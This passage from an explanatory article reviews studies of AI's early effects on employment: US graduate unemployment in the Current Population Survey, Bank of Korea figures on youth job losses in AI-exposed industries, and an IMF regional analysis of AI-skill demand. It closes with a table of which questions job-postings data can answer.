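If fewer firms are hiring young people, we might expect more graduates to be out of work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer, and because 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to appear.

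There was no significant rise in young graduates' unemployment rate in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

The result is good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment. It is weaker evidence against a moderate fall in hiring, because the survey includes few recent graduates in any one month. Suppose it had reached 1,000 of them in each of two summers, and 8 per cent were unemployed. The margin of error for the change would be about 2.4 percentage points:

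1.96 × √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.024

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 graduates would normally find work in exposed occupations, and employers hire 10 per cent fewer of them. Fifty graduates then miss out on those jobs. If 30 of them take other jobs or go back to university, the other 20 are unemployed, which raises the unemployment rate by 2 points. The survey might not detect that increase. It would also count a graduate serving coffee as employed, even though this is the outcome Georgieva worries about.

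Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll result can therefore both be right. Young people may be finding less work in exposed occupations and more elsewhere, with little rise in youth unemployment.

### Young workers in South Korea

The Bank of Korea's research began with a note by Oh and Han (2025), *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, published in October. They used National Pension Service subscriber records, which cover far more workers than a survey could, to count jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 in industries with high and low exposure to AI. Over three years, this age group lost 211,000 jobs, 208,000 of them in highly exposed industries. Employment of people in their fifties rose even where exposure was high. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder* (2025) attributes this to their jobs requiring social skills, such as collaborating and managing an organisation.

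The bank updated the figures in August 2026. By then young people had lost 285,000 jobs over four years, 268,000 of them (94 per cent) in highly exposed industries. If the two notes use the same definitions, young people lost 74,000 jobs in the last year, slightly more than the earlier average of 70,000 a year. About 60,000 of these were in highly exposed industries, a somewhat smaller share than before.

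The update also looked at hiring. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that young people made up 36.9 per cent of new hires from 2014 to 2019 and 29.3 per cent from 2024 to 2026. The bank still found no significant change in most of the main employment indicators.

South Korea's falling birth rate means there are fewer young people each year, so youth employment and the youth share of hires would both tend to fall even without AI. This can't easily explain why 94 per cent of the losses were in exposed industries, because a smaller youth population should reduce youth employment in other industries too. But that figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of young workers were in exposed industries to begin with. If it was 60 per cent, an evenly spread decline would put 60 per cent of the losses there.

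Employment in an age group can also change because people get older. IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that people in their fifties held 230,000 more jobs, including 173,000 more in exposed industries. Some of them were 49 when the count began and already had those jobs, so the increase doesn't show that employers hired 173,000 older workers in place of young ones.

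The bank also measured exposure by industry, so it counts a receptionist at a software company as exposed but may not count a programmer at a shipyard. Repeating the count by occupation would show whether the losses were in work that AI can do.

### US regions where employers want AI skills

In the IMF note of January 2026, Jaumotte and colleagues directly link postings to employment. They used Lightcast postings to find when employers in each US commuting zone, an area where most people both live and work, first asked for new AI skills. They then used American Community Survey data to compare later employment in areas with more and less demand for these skills.

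Five years later, each extra percentage point of demand for AI skills was associated with 6.3 per cent lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as many clerical jobs. Demand in these occupations had risen by 0.57 of a point, which gives the 3.6 per cent figure (6.3 × 0.57 ≈ 3.6). That figure is a difference between regions, not a national loss of jobs. There was no significant effect in occupations with high exposure and high complementarity, and the spread of AI skills did not raise employment overall.

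Comparing whole areas has an advantage over comparing firms because it includes jobs lost at local rivals when their customers switch to firms that use AI. The note gives such switching as one reason French research found that firms using AI hired more.

Vacancies moved in the same direction as employment. The note cites a regression by Pizzinelli and colleagues on US vacancies between 2019 and 2023 that used a measure of how many local firms had adopted AI. A difference in adoption about as large as the gap between Boston and Portland, Oregon, was associated with 2.5 per cent lower growth in vacancies for exposed occupations with low complementarity, relative to those with high complementarity.

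But the 3.6 per cent figure mostly reflects an earlier generation of AI. The note came out in January 2026, so in any area it tracked for five years, demand for AI skills must have first appeared by about the start of 2021, well before ChatGPT. Today's models could have larger or smaller effects, which may take less than five years to appear.

Areas where employers want AI skills also differ from others in ways that affect jobs, such as housing costs. Employment in occupations with low exposure was also 4 to 5 per cent lower after one year and after three, which is a reason for caution. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in exposed occupations may have spilled over, for instance because people who lose office jobs spend less in local shops. Something unrelated to AI may also have been holding back employment in those areas.

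### Questions for postings and for other data

A very large set of postings is enough for some questions about AI and work, but others require different records.

| Question | Are postings enough? | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Do employers advertise fewer jobs in exposed occupations, relative to others? | Yes | Consistent websites and occupation codes |
| When did the gap open, and is it still growing? | Yes | Several years of postings from before ChatGPT |
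| Do employers ask for AI skills more often? | Yes | The full text of advertisements |
| Do employers hire fewer people? | Only with other data | Hires from payrolls or employer surveys |
| Has employment fallen? | Only with other data | Hires and separations, or a direct count of workers |
| Do young people lose out most? | Only with other data | The ages of workers and new hires |
| Did AI cause the fall in postings? | Only with other data | Firms' use of AI, and a reason for adopting it that is unrelated to hiring plans |
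| Do firms lay people off because of AI? | No | Separation records and the reasons for dismissal |
| Do people work fewer hours? | No | Payroll hours or household surveys |
| Are more people unemployed? | No | Household surveys |
| Do existing staff earn less? | No | Pay records for the same workers over time |
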